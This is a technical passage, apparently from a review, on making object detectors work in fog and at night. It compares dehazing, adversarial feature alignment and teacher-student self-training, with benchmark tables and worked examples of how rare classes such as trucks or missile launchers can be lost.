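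In the same study, fixed enhancers made small objects harder to detect. On DARK FACE, a set of night scenes with many tiny faces, YOLOv3 scored 60.0 on the original images, but 48.9 after retraining on the output of SMG and 49.1 on that of NeRCo, two enhancers that were then among the best by image quality. YOLA reached 61.5. Hong and colleagues suggest that the enhancers destroy the fine detail of small faces, and the same would presumably be a risk for distant vehicles.

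### Dehazing compared with training on fog

In fog, too, the choice is between cleaning up the image and training the detector on foggy images. Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*, compared the two for small drones filmed against the sky. They trained YOLO11 detectors in three sizes on 80 per cent of 5,834 images, replacing none, some or all of the clear training images with foggy versions. They tested each detector on clear images, on images with five densities of fog, and on the foggy images after DehazeFormer, a transformer network, had dehazed them.

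Fog mainly caused detectors trained only on clear images to miss drones, while false alarms rose little. Dehazing helped them detect some of the missed drones in moderate and heavy fog but never restored clear-sky accuracy. Training on foggy images helped more, and dehazing then added little and sometimes lowered the score.

The team also tracked drones through four videos. Their measure, MOTA, is one minus the number of errors (missed drones, false boxes and swapped identities) divided by the number of true drone positions, so it is negative when errors outnumber those positions. The figures below are averages of their scores for a tracker called ByteTrack over the four videos and three detector sizes. The fog level β has no physical unit here because the team estimated only relative distances.

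| Detector trained on | Clear | Light fog (β = 0.4) | Light, dehazed | Medium fog (β = 1.6) | Medium, dehazed | Heavy fog (β = 3.6) | Heavy, dehazed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear images | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Half foggy images | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Foggy images only | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

In heavy fog, dehazing more than tripled the score of detectors trained on clear images, but training on fog without dehazing worked much better. In light fog, dehazing lowered the average score of the clear-trained detectors because of a few large losses. In the most difficult video, the small clear-trained detector scored 0.05 in clear air, 0.27 in light fog and −0.07 after dehazing. Light fog probably hid background clutter that the detector would have mistaken for drones, and dehazing made it visible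 again. Pouladi and colleagues did not run clear videos through the dehazer, so light fog is their closest test of whether dehazing harms a good image.

The choice of tracker can make the harm from dehazing much worse. On one heavy-fog video, dehazing cut the scores of both fog-trained medium detectors from 0.84 to 0.30 with BoT-SORT, but only from 0.92 to 0.89 and from 0.90 to 0.78 with ByteTrack.

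These averages rest on little footage, since the steps between possible scores imply only about 83, 100 and 200 drone positions in three of the four videos. The test was also easy for both remedies, because the team trained the dehazer and the detectors on fog from the same formula that produced the test fog. Real fog would probably reduce the benefit of each. The dehazer's typical error was about 3 of 256 grey levels in the lightest fog and 16 in the heaviest. These errors are low, but sky fills most of each image, so a smudged drone a few pixels wide barely affects them.

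### The time cost, and when to leave an image alone

An enhancer delays every detection. Huang and colleagues measured speed on 640-by-640-pixel images, presumably with the RTX 3090 desktop graphics card they used for their other experiments.

| Method | Frames per second | Milliseconds per frame |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 alone | 103 | 9.7 |
| With SCI | 101 | 9.9 |
| With AMIEOD | 70 | 14.3 |
| With YOLA | 67 | 14.9 |
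| With IA-YOLO's image filters | 56 | 17.9 |

The number of calculations an enhancer adds is a poor guide to the delay it causes. IA-YOLO's filters add 0.05 per cent to the arithmetic but nearly double the time per frame. Where arithmetic is the bottleneck, running the enhancer on a smaller image can help. Morawski and colleagues computed the brightening curves on a copy reduced 32 times in each direction, which cut the enhancer's calculations about a thousandfold and lowered the score on LOD by 0.1 points.

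Delays would be longer on a drone's or vehicle's own computer than on a desktop graphics card. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *WTEFNet* that their system, which combines enhancement, noise removal and detection, runs in real time on a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer for vehicles and robots. They added the noise removal partly because Zero-DCE leaves visible greyish-white noise.

A router that leaves good images untouched is useful when enhancement helps some images and harms others, and the router can tell them apart. For drone detectors trained on clear images, dehazing raises the score in heavy fog about five times as much as it lowers it in light fog. If those were the only two conditions, dehazing every frame would help overall if more than about one frame in six showed heavy fog. A reliable router would avoid the loss on the light-fog frames. There is much less to gain for detectors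 trained on fog, because dehazing changes their average score by at most 0.05.

AMIEOD gained little from enhancement after training on dark images. Its router raised the score from 81.9 without enhancement to 82.1, but cut the speed from 103 to 70 frames per second. Choosing among the four versions at random gave 81.3 to 81.6, so the router did better than chance.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *C2FXNet*, move the routing inside the detector. Their network estimates whether a scene is foggy, dark or clear and weights three sets of layers accordingly, without producing an enhanced image. It reached 71.1 per cent mAP on ExDark and 63.7 on RTTS, a set of real foggy images. The ExDark score is not comparable with AMIEOD's, because Fang and colleagues used five classes instead of twelve and built their training set from artificially darkened and fogged photographs. Their method also relies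 on a separate vision-language model to describe each image in words. If that model had to run on every frame, it could take far more time than any of the enhancers above.

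## How does feature alignment work, and when does it mislead?

Feature alignment trains the detector so that its internal features look alike for clear and foggy scenes, without altering the images. If they do, the layers that learned to recognise trucks on clear days should also recognise them in fog. Training needs labelled clear images and unlabelled foggy ones, and the adapted detector runs no slower. In synthetic fog, the method has raised scores by ten points or more over the same detector without adaptation. It can mislead when the two sets of images contain different mixes of objects, as day and night images often do, because matching the features overall can make those of empty road resemble those of a truck.

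### How the training works

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, set out the standard method for classifiers. It adds a second, smaller network, the domain classifier, which learns to tell from the features which domain an image came from. For clear and foggy images, each training step runs as follows:

1. The backbone (the layers that turn pixels into features) processes a labelled clear image and an unlabelled foggy one.
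2. The remaining layers make predictions from the clear image's features. Comparing these with the true labels gives the task loss.
3. The domain classifier receives the features of both images and estimates the probability p that they came from the foggy one.
4. The domain classifier adjusts its weights to lower its own loss. The backbone adjusts its weights to lower the task loss and raise the domain classifier's loss.

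The domain classifier's loss, with d = 0 for clear and d = 1 for foggy, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{dom} = -\,[\,d\log p + (1-d)\log(1-p)\,]$$

and the backbone's weights θ change by the rule

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \mu\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{task}}{\partial \theta} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{dom}}{\partial \theta}\right)$$

Here, μ is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the alignment. The second minus sign comes from a gradient reversal layer between the backbone and the domain classifier. This layer passes features forward unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient on its way back, so standard training software can update both networks together. If alignment succeeds, the domain classifier does no better than chance, and p stays near 0.5. The developer discards the domain classifier after training.

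### Aligning whole images and single objects

*Domain Adaptive Faster R-CNN for Object Detection in the Wild* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) applied this method to detection with two domain classifiers. The image-level classifier predicts the domain at every position in the backbone's feature map, each of which corresponds to a patch of the image. It matches general properties such as lighting, style and scale. The object-level classifier predicts the domain from the features of each region the detector proposes as a possible object, and matches the appearance, size and viewpoint of objects. A third loss term keeps the two classifiers' outputs consistent.

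Faster R-CNN trained only on Cityscapes scored 18.8 mAP50 on Foggy Cityscapes. Image-level alignment alone raised this to 25.7, object-level alignment alone to 26.3, and both together to 26.6. Adding the consistency term to both raised the score to 27.6. The two levels seem to correct mostly the same errors, since either one alone achieved most of the gain.

Object-level alignment depends on the detector's own proposals, because the foggy images have no labelled boxes. In another test, Chen and colleagues resized the target images, and performance fell more with object-level alignment than with image-level alignment. They suggest that the proposals no longer lined up with the objects, so the domain classifier was comparing the wrong regions.

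### The bound behind the idea

The theoretical case for alignment comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For a model that sorts inputs into two classes, they proved that

$$\varepsilon_T \le \varepsilon_S + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \varepsilon_{joint}$$

plus a term that shrinks as the number of unlabelled images grows. The error in the target domain, ε_T, is at most the sum of three things: the error in the source domain, half the distance between the domains, and the lowest total error that any single model of the same type could reach on both domains together. The distance d measures how much more often two such models can disagree in one domain than in the other.

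Developers can estimate a distance of this kind without target labels by training a domain classifier. If the classifier is wrong on a share e of new examples, the estimate is 2(1 − 2e). A classifier that only guesses gives a distance of 0, and one that is wrong 10 per cent of the time gives 1.6. The bound uses half the distance, here 0.8, so it would allow a target error of over 80 per cent. The bound is too loose to predict accuracy and mainly shows what developers should try to reduce.

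Training on labelled clear images lowers the first term, and alignment lowers the second. Nobody can measure the third without target labels, and alignment can raise it. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows this with points on a line. Source points are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 are positive. Target points are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 are positive. The rule "positive between −0.5 and 1.5" makes no mistakes in either domain.

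Alignment now shifts the source points up by one and the target points down by one. Both sets then fill the range from 0 to 1, so a domain classifier can do no better than chance at telling them apart. But the positives are now the upper half of the source and the lower half of the target, so any rule that is right about every source point is wrong about every target point. Alignment has reduced the distance between the two sets from its maximum to zero and raised the joint error from 0 to 1.

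### Many trucks by day, few at night

A change in the mix of objects can do similar damage in a detector. Suppose a developer aligns 1,000 regions from day images with 1,000 from night images, and trucks appear in 300 of the day regions but only 50 of the night regions. The rest are background. At first, the detector gives trucks similar features by day and at night, so 300 of the 350 regions with truck features come from day images. The domain classifier learns that a region with truck features has about an 86 per cent chance of coming from a day image.

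The backbone can remove this clue in two ways. It can make day trucks look less like trucks, but this raises the training loss because the day images are labelled. Or it can give night background the features of a truck, which no label penalises. If the detector makes no errors by day and the day and night features match perfectly, 300 of the night regions must have truck features. At most 50 of them contain a truck, so at least 250 are false alarms and precision is at most 17 per cent. A detector that reported no trucks at night would be wrong about only 50 regions.

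Zhao and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If the class mixes differ by more than the features do, then

$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(d_{JS}(Y_S,Y_T) - d_{JS}(Z_S,Z_T)\bigr)^2$$

where d_JS is a standard distance between two distributions, Y stands for the class mix and Z for the features. Better alignment makes the last distance smaller and so raises the minimum error. In the truck example the formula gives a minimum of only about 4 per cent, while counting regions gives 25, so the real cost can be much higher than the bound. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods that combine invariant features with low source error "fundamentally flawed" when class mixes differ.

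That verdict seems too strong for partial alignment. Chen and colleagues gave their alignment terms a weight of only 0.1, and aligning features this weakly may correct more errors than it causes. But the risk is real for trucks, which were about fourteen times rarer at night in the test sets that Mahin and colleagues used. If each truck filled one region, perfect alignment would then give about 13 false trucks for every real one at night.

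Foggy Cityscapes has the same class mix as Cityscapes, so results on it cannot reveal this failure. They also cannot test the assumption behind Chen and colleagues' method, that the same features imply the same chance of each object in both domains. If that assumption held and the features matched, trucks would have to be equally common in both domains. This is true of rendered fog, but often not of day and night images.

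### Aligning class by class

One remedy is class-wise alignment, which compares trucks only with trucks. It can use one domain classifier per class, so it no longer matters that the day images contain six times as many trucks. *Transfer Adaptation Learning* (2019), a survey, describes the objection that a single domain classifier matches the overall distributions but ignores the clusters within them.

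Class-wise alignment needs class labels, which the night images lack, so the detector has to supply them. If it mistakes a dark shipping container for a truck, alignment pulls the container's features further towards those of trucks. Reweighting the day images has a similar problem. In the example above, counting each day truck as about one eighth of a region would lower the share of trucks by day to the 5 per cent found at night, but the developer would first have to know the night share.

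A compromise is to align objects without separating them by class. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) notes that plain adversarial alignment has brought only limited gains in detectors and recommends focusing on object-related features. This would stop the large areas of road and sky in most images from dominating the comparison, but it would not correct a mismatch between classes such as trucks and cars.

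### Alignment in a real-time transformer

Lv, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RT-DATR*, applied object-focused alignment to RT-DETR, a transformer detector fast enough for live video. They added domain classifiers at three stages:

- In the backbone, a domain classifier judges each position at three scales, and a second loss counts only positions inside objects. In target images, these are the boxes that the detector predicts with a score above 0.5.
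- In the encoder, which combines information from across the image, another classifier aligns features of the scene as a whole.
- In the decoder, each predicted box comes from a vector called an object query. Aligning these vectors directly might disturb the predictions, so a separate vector gathers information from them, and the domain classifier sees only that vector.

Another loss keeps the class predictions consistent across the decoder's layers. The team ignored classes when aligning objects, to avoid spreading the detector's labelling errors. But a truck that scores only 0.3 in thick fog gets no object-level alignment, even though such objects need it most.

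The table compares RT-DATR with its own source-only model, using backbones of 34 and 50 layers. All scores are AP50 or mAP50. Sim10K contains images from a video game, and KITTI contains real street scenes from a different camera. Both tests cover only cars.

| Source and target images | 34 layers, source-only | 34 layers, RT-DATR | 50 layers, source-only | 50 layers, RT-DATR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
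| Cityscapes, Foggy Cityscapes | 35.6 | 50.4 | 42.6 | 52.7 |
| Cityscapes, BDD100K by day | 38.1 | 43.7 | 41.9 | 46.4 |
| Sim10K, Cityscapes | 60.8 | 67.2 | – | – |
| KITTI, Cityscapes | 45.5 | 50.3 | – | – |

The BDD100K row gives the mean of the seven class scores. Lv and colleagues report lower averages, such as 36.7 and 40.7 for the larger backbone, apparently because they divided the sum by eight.

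The gain in fog is large, but with the smaller backbone, nearly a third of it comes from trains, a rare class in Cityscapes. Their score rose from 7.2 to 43.4. With the larger backbone, the score for trucks rose from 31.5 to 41.2 and the score for people from 41.4 to 49.9. The smaller gain on BDD100K might reflect its different mix of objects, but the cities and cameras differ too. The team used only daytime images from BDD100K, so none of the four tests measures the effect of alignment at night.

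Each part of the method helped when Lv and colleagues added it alone to the smaller model in fog. Backbone alignment added 10.0 points, encoder alignment 7.2, decoder alignment 5.3 and the consistency loss 1.9. All four together added 14.8 points, compared with 24.4 for the sum of the separate gains, so their effects overlap considerably, although the team calls the parts orthogonal. The backbone result is surprising because earlier research had found that aligning backbone features directly often harms transformer detectors. Judging each position separately or giving objects extra weight may explain the difference, but the team did not test these two changes individually.

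Comparisons with other methods reflect the underlying detector more than the alignment. In fog, RT-DATR scored 52.7 and CAT, an adaptation method for Faster R-CNN, scored 52.5. Without adaptation, however, RT-DATR's underlying detector, RT-DETR, scored 42.6, while the Faster R-CNN baseline scored 18.4. A source-only transformer trained by Abedi and colleagues reached 56.1 on Foggy Cityscapes, more than RT-DATR with adaptation, although the density of the fog may have differed. Kay and colleagues found that many adaptation methods do not beat a source-only model with the same architecture and training settings.

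RT-DATR keeps the speed of its base detector because it uses the added parts only in training. The smaller version takes 6.3 milliseconds per image on an Nvidia T4, a data-centre graphics card.

### Why training can become unstable

In adversarial training, the backbone raises a loss that the domain classifier lowers. Each network's update changes the problem the other has to solve, so training can oscillate without converging.

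The gradient can also become too small or too large. For a foggy image, the slope of the domain loss with respect to the classifier's raw output has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the classifier assigns to "foggy". Early in training, clear and foggy features may differ so much that p reaches 0.999. The slope is then 0.001, and the backbone learns almost nothing from it. *Small Data Challenges in Big Data Era* (2019) lists this vanishing gradient as a weakness of the method. Ganin and colleagues point to a remedy used in image-generating networks, where the backbone's gradient is computed from a different loss that stays steep.

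If the classifier instead mistakes one unusual foggy image for a clear one, with p = 0.001, the slope is 0.999, about a thousand times as large, and that image can dominate the update. *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS* (2020), a speech synthesis study, describes the usual protection, which is to cap the size of the gradient from the domain classifier.

Even when training is stable, accuracy on the target domain can fall if it runs too long. Zhao and colleagues trained networks to read digits in one dataset while aligning their features with those of another dataset that had a different mix of digits. Accuracy on the target digits rose in fewer than ten iterations, then gradually fell while accuracy on the source digits kept improving. A developer therefore can't detect the decline from source accuracy. The domain classifier's loss doesn't reveal it either, because it can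 show that the features of the two domains match overall, but not that trucks in one are matched with trucks in the other. Detecting the decline requires some labelled target images, although the method was meant to work without them.

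## Why can self-training erase rare objects?

In self-training, a detector labels the new images and then trains on those labels. This often raises average accuracy, but a rare class can disappear from the detector's output even when the average improves. Detectors usually give rare objects low scores, so only a few of them may receive labels. Training treats the unlabeled ones as background, which teaches the detector to ignore them.

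### The teacher-student loop

Most current methods use two copies of one detector: a teacher, which produces the labels, and a student, which learns from them. Wang, Shen and Lauer (2024), in *Adversarial Defense Teacher for Cross-Domain Object Detection under Poor Visibility Conditions*, describe the usual procedure. The developer trains a detector on labelled day images and copies it to make the teacher and the student. Each training step then runs as follows:

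1. The teacher processes an unlabelled night image after a weak alteration, such as a mirror flip.
2. Boxes that score above a confidence threshold become pseudo-labels.
3. The student processes the same image after a strong alteration, such as blurring it or removing its colour. The loss measures how far the student's output differs from the pseudo-labels.
4. The student also trains on labelled day images, and its weights change to lower both losses.
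5. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's, by the exponential moving average

$$\theta_{teacher} \leftarrow \varphi\,\theta_{teacher} + (1-\varphi)\,\theta_{student}$$

*Debiased Teacher for Day-to-Night Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2025) sets φ to 0.9996, so each step moves the teacher's weights 0.04 per cent of the way towards the student's. After about 1,700 steps, the teacher's starting weights still make up half of the average. This slow averaging protects the labels from a single bad update, but an error that has entered the teacher fades just as slowly.

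The strong alteration is meant to make the student find the same objects from less evidence. Wang and colleagues observed that blurring often leaves the predictions almost unchanged, so the student learns little. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *De-Simplifying Pseudo Labels to Enhancing Domain Adaptive Object Detection*, found a similar problem when adapting a detector from photographs to comics. Refreshing the pseudo-labels during training made them more accurate but lowered the detector's score from 46.5 to 46.1 mAP. They attribute the drop to a large share of easy examples, which the detector already handled well and which barely changed its weights.

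### What the threshold does to 40 missile launchers

Raising the score threshold for pseudo-labels, as for detections, removes false boxes but also discards real objects. No single threshold suits every class. *Rethinking Pseudo Labels for Semi-Supervised Object Detection* (2021) notes that rare classes get lower scores and seldom pass a high threshold, while lowering it for all classes adds false boxes in the common ones. The best threshold also changes during training. *Teaching in adverse scenes* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study of drone images in fog, points out that scores generally rise late in training, so a fixed threshold then admits more wrong boxes.

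Suppose a set of unlabelled night images contains 2,000 cars and 40 missile launchers. At a threshold of 0.5, the teacher keeps 60 per cent of the cars and 5 per cent of the launchers.

| Invented example | Cars | Launchers |
|---|---|---|
| Present in the images | 2,000 | 40 |
| Labelled in the first round | 1,200 | 2 |
| Taught as background | 800 | 38 |
| Score that minimises the student's loss | 0.60 | 0.05 |
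| Labelled in the next round | 2,000 | 0 |

The fourth row assumes that the student cannot tell a labelled launcher from an unlabelled one. One launcher in twenty carries a label, so the average classification loss for a launcher with score p is

$$-0.05\log p - 0.95\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at p = 0.05. For cars, the lowest point is at 0.60. Once the teacher has caught up with the student, every car passes the threshold of 0.5 and no launcher does. The 40 launchers are then all background, and no night image contributes a launcher label any more. This is confirmation bias: the loop reinforces the teacher's errors because the student treats them as the truth.

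Real detectors change less abruptly. A launcher under a street lamp looks different from one in the dark, so their scores differ, and labelled launchers in the day images raise all the scores. But the student can fit both sets of labels by recognising launchers in daylight and treating dark ones as background. Good performance on day images is therefore no evidence that the student can still detect launchers at night.

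### Low scores, missing labels and a daytime teacher

Three separate faults combine in this example. First, the detector has seen few launchers and gives even clear ones low scores. This can also happen by day, and a different threshold for launchers could partly correct it.

Another reason is that the loss treats unlabelled areas as background. Dropping an uncertain label for a real object therefore trains the student to classify that object as background, whereas ignoring that part of the image would only lose some information. Human labels can cause the same problem when annotators miss an object. In *Adapt, Label, Distill*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show a farm image in which their teacher found a pig that the annotators had missed.

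The teacher also starts as a daytime detector, so the launchers it labels at night tend to be those that still look much as they do by day. *Predicting Class Distribution Shift for Reliable Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2023) found that pseudo-labels were unreliable early in training even when the method was given the exact class mix of the target images. *Towards Unbiased Source-Free Object Detection via Vision Foundation Models* (2026) describes adapted detectors that remain skewed towards the source domain and accumulate errors. Since the teacher is an average of past students, it has no independent way to correct these errors. Lavoie, Mahmoud and Waslander (2025), in *Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection*, call this coupling of learning and labelling brittle.

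### A threshold for each class

Class-specific thresholds accept rare objects at lower confidence scores. *Refined Pseudo labeling for Source-free Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2023) sets each threshold from the class's share of all predicted objects and recalculates it every 500 steps. Cars and people therefore get higher thresholds than trucks and trains. If 100 of 3,000 predicted boxes are labelled as launchers, the rule discards only about the lowest-scoring 3 per cent of those 100, even if many of the rest are really shipping containers. *Semi-Supervised and Long-Tailed Object Detection with CascadeMatch* (2023) sets each threshold at the mean of the class's scores plus a multiple of their spread. *Adversarial Attacked Teacher for Unsupervised Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2024) warns that class-specific thresholds often add false positives.

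Zhang, Xu and Agrawal (2026), in *Simple Supervision Is Hard to Beat*, tested such thresholds using a few human labels. They adapted a transformer detector from Cityscapes to Foggy Cityscapes and labelled a random 5 per cent of the foggy training images, or about 150. They first used these labels as ordinary training examples, then tried ten ways of also using them to guide the self-training. The table shows AP50 for cars, a common class, and for three rarer classes. The base method is DDT, which is source-free and dates from 2025.

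| Training | Car | Truck | Bus | Train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDT without labels | 73.4 | 32.5 | 57.0 | 41.7 |
| With 5% labelled images | 78.1 | 40.6 | 63.7 | 49.4 |
| Labels, and thresholds set from the class mix | 78.3 | 42.2 | 63.2 | 50.9 |
| Labels, and thresholds set from measured precision | 78.2 | 39.2 | 65.1 | 51.8 |
| Labels, and rejected boxes restored as full labels | 74.9 | 40.6 | 50.7 | 20.4 |
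| Labels, and rejected boxes restored as "some object" | 78.4 | 40.9 | 62.5 | 49.8 |

Neither threshold rule helped all three rarer classes. Their scores changed by between −1.4 and +2.4 points, which could be due to chance, since even the mean over all classes typically varied by about a point between repeated runs. Training directly on the labelled images raised scores by 8.1 points for trucks, 7.7 for trains and 6.8 for buses, but by only 1.2 for bicycles.

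A few human labels therefore seem the most reliable way to protect rare classes, if the labelled images contain those classes. In the launcher example, a random 5 per cent of the images would include about two launchers, so someone would have to search for more.

### Soft targets and low-confidence labels

A soft target passes the teacher's uncertainty on to the student. The student might learn to output 0.40 for launcher, 0.35 for truck and 0.25 for background, instead of receiving the label "launcher" or no label. The launcher then still has some influence on training, even though its score fell below the threshold.

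Yang and colleagues used a related method that weights each pseudo-label in proportion to the teacher's confidence. Their teacher was SAM 3, a large general-purpose vision model, which they first trained on a small labelled set. On waste-sorting images, the weighting raised a small student's score, averaged over the stricter range of overlaps, from 48.9 to 50.3. This weighting still favours common classes, because a launcher detected with a confidence of 0.55 counts little more than half as much as a car detected with 0.95. *Rethinking Pseudo Labels for Semi-Supervised Object Detection* instead gives rare classes more weight.

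Yang and colleagues also stopped the loss from treating uncertain boxes as background. Boxes scoring between 0.25 and 0.5 remain attached to their part of the image but have a weight of zero, so the student does not learn to treat that part as either an object or background. This "zero-gating" added only 0.15 points, and the result is not broken down by class. If 15 of the 38 missed launchers scored in that range, zero-gating would protect those 15, but training would still treat the other 23 as background. When the team widened the range by raising its upper limit to 0.85, the scores of three student models fell by 3.4 to 4.6 points because too many correct labels no longer counted.

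Zhang and colleagues also compared two methods, LPU and LPLD, that learn directly from low-confidence boxes. In synthetic fog, without target labels, LPU scored 48.7 mAP50 and LPLD scored 47.0, against 32.6 for the source-only model. On real American streets by day, LPU scored 21.1, below the source-only score of 26.2, and LPLD scored 28.5. DDT and PETS, which mainly change the teacher-student updates, scored 34.8 and 36.2. Low-confidence boxes may be useful when fog is the only change but unreliable when the streets and cameras change as well. The comparison has no per-class scores for LPU or LPLD, so it is unknown whether either helped the rare classes.

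Restoring rejected boxes can make the detection of rare objects worse. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network on the labelled images to pick out rejected boxes that contained real objects, then added those boxes as full labels. The score for trains fell from 49.4 to 20.4, and the score for buses fell from 63.7 to 50.7. A milder version trained the student only to detect that some object was there, without naming its class. This avoided the losses but barely improved the scores for the rarer classes.

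### Contrastive training

Contrastive training makes the detector's internal features more similar for objects with the same pseudo-label and less similar for objects with different ones. This could separate launchers from trucks, but wrong pseudo-labels do the same harm as in class-wise alignment.

The supplement to *Debiased Teacher for Day-to-Night Domain Adaptive Object Detection* lists class scores on Foggy Cityscapes for Contrastive Mean Teacher, a 2023 method. Contrastive Mean Teacher reached 50.3 mAP50, compared with 47.6 for MIC, which hides parts of the image so that the student has to rely on context. On trains, however, Contrastive Mean Teacher scored 38.8 and MIC 55.3, both far above the source-only model's 6.6. A developer who chose the method with the higher mean would gain 2.7 points overall but lose 16.5 on trains. The methods differ in other ways too, so the contrastive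 loss may not be the cause of the lower train score.

### How Debiased Teacher protects rare classes

Cui and colleagues designed Debiased Teacher to adapt detectors from day to night, and it addresses all three faults. To reduce the daytime bias, it darkens labelled day images to about a tenth of their brightness on average, then adds sensor noise and simulated lens flare.

It also cuts objects out of these darkened images and pastes them into real night images, and pastes objects from night images into the darkened ones. The objects from day images bring their true labels with them, so the student sees correctly labelled rare objects in night scenes even if the teacher finds none. The method chooses which class to paste with probability

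$$\tilde r_i = \frac{(1-r_i)^4}{\sum_j (1-r_j)^4}$$

where r_i is the class's current share of all objects. A class with a 2 per cent share is about 15 times as likely to be pasted as one with 50 per cent.

The last part selects the pseudo-labels. Each class has its own threshold, but the formula keeps these between 0.8 and 0.95. With six classes whose average confidence lies between 0.5 and 0.9, the thresholds would all fall between about 0.89 and 0.95, so setting them separately would do little for rare objects. An exception for boxes that miss the threshold but score above 0.5 may help more. Such a box becomes a label if the student predicts the same class in nearly the same place. This agreement is weak confirmation, however, because the teacher is an average of past students and may share their mistakes.

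Cui and colleagues tested the method on TDND, a driving dataset with heavy rain and snow. They used 1,916 labelled day images and 7,663 unlabelled night images. 2PCNet and SOCCER are earlier adaptation methods. The scores are AP50 at night.

| Method | Mean | Car | Person | Bus | Minibus | Truck | Traffic sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 30.2 | 56.3 | 30.3 | 32.3 | 12.8 | 20.6 | 28.8 |
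| 2PCNet | 35.6 | 77.4 | 39.3 | 52.5 | 8.4 | 10.5 | 25.9 |
| SOCCER | 37.4 | 73.9 | 17.4 | 51.4 | 16.2 | 38.7 | 26.5 |
| Debiased Teacher | 46.7 | 79.8 | 48.3 | 57.6 | 20.9 | 40.8 | 32.8 |
| Oracle | 38.2 | 71.9 | 42.1 | 39.8 | 17.4 | 26.9 | 30.9 |

Debiased Teacher improved every class, including minibuses and trucks, the two on which the source-only model did worst. The size of the gain is less certain, because the method beats even the oracle in all six classes, so the oracle and the source-only model probably had a weaker training procedure. The plain baseline in the team's ablation, which scored 34.5, is a fairer starting point for measuring the gain.

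Pasting helped only when it favoured rare classes. It raised the mean on TDND from 38.7 to 44.8 with the frequency rule, but lowered it to 37.6 without the rule. Selecting pseudo-labels more carefully then added 1.9 points, compared with 4.7 points when nothing was pasted, so the gains from the two parts seem to largely overlap. The day images also had to be darkened before pasting. With unaltered day objects, the complete method scored 41.7, below the 43.4 it scored without pasting.

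On BDD100K, the gains again went mostly to less common classes. Compared with the source-only model, scores rose from 32.8 to 45.7 for motorcycles, from 28.9 to 35.7 for riders and from 47.8 to 54.8 for trucks. The score for cars fell from 66.6 to 63.2, ten points below the oracle. That trade might suit a user who cares more about detecting motorcycles than cars.

The published means exaggerate the overall gain on BDD100K. They are 50.9 for Debiased Teacher, 41.1 for the source-only model and 46.2 for the oracle. The last two match the sum of the nine class scores divided by ten. Dividing by nine gives 45.6 for the source-only model and 51.4 for the oracle, so Debiased Teacher gained between five and six points and roughly matched the oracle.

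### How the mean rises while a class disappears

Two of the methods tested on TDND raised the mean score (mAP) but lowered the scores for some classes. 2PCNet raised mAP by 5.4 points, while the score for trucks fell by half and the score for minibuses by a third. SOCCER raised mAP by 7.2 points, while the score for people fell from 30.3 to 17.4. Because mAP weights all classes equally, it still rises by one point if seven classes gain four points each and an eighth falls from 20 to zero.

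Average precision for each class can also hide the loss, because it depends only on how the detections in that class are ranked. Suppose self-training divides the confidence score of every launcher detection by ten, including false alarms. The ranking and the average precision stay the same. But a launcher that scored 0.6 now scores 0.06, so it disappears from an operator's display that shows only detections scoring 0.5 or higher.

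A test report should therefore list, for each class:

- the number of true objects in the test images, and how many separate scenes they come from
- the share of these objects detected at the threshold used in operation, before and after adaptation, with a range of uncertainty
- the number of false alarms per thousand images at the same threshold
- average precision for the source-only model, the adapted model and the oracle
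- the classes that the detector assigned to objects it misidentified
- the number of pseudo-labels at the start and end of training

The range of uncertainty matters most for rare classes, such as the 22 night-time trucks in Mahin and colleagues' test. It is wider still if many of the objects show the same vehicle in successive frames.

Pseudo-label counts are the only item on the list that needs no labelled night images. In the launcher example, the count falls from two to zero in one round while the count for cars rises from 1,200 to 2,000. If the developer trains on a fixed set of images, the number of launchers in them stays the same, so a falling count means the detector now misses launchers it used to detect or has stopped mistaking other objects for launchers. A person can tell which by looking at the discarded boxes.

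## How can a detector adapt after it leaves the laboratory?

A detector in the field can adapt between missions on a set of collected images, or during use on each image as it arrives. Adapting on a collected set has raised scores in synthetic fog by about 16 points. Adapting during use has produced anything from large losses to gains of 25 points. The largest gains came in thick synthetic fog, while a much stronger detector gained only 1.5 points.

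### What is lost without the original images

Source-free adaptation drops the labelled clear images, so every label the student learns from comes from the detector itself. Two recent methods try to make up for this loss. *Dual-Rate Dynamic Teacher for Source-Free Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) changes how the teacher follows the student. *Towards Unbiased Source-Free Object Detection via Vision Foundation Models* introduces DSOD, which adds features from a second network. Both start from the same transformer detector, Deformable DETR, and adapt it from Cityscapes to the version of Foggy Cityscapes with the thickest fog. MRT, a teacher-student method from 2023, also uses this detector but keeps the labelled clear images. The scores are AP50, and the mean covers eight classes.

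| Version | Clear images used while adapting | Mean | Car | Truck | Bus | Train |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | – | 29.5 | 47.0 | 13.0 | 29.1 | 6.5 |
| Dual-Rate Dynamic Teacher | No | 45.5 | 65.4 | 25.8 | 43.0 | 39.7 |
| DSOD | No | 48.1 | 64.6 | 35.8 | 51.1 | 38.0 |
| DSOD, distilled | No | 46.9 | 67.9 | 32.6 | 45.1 | 38.5 |
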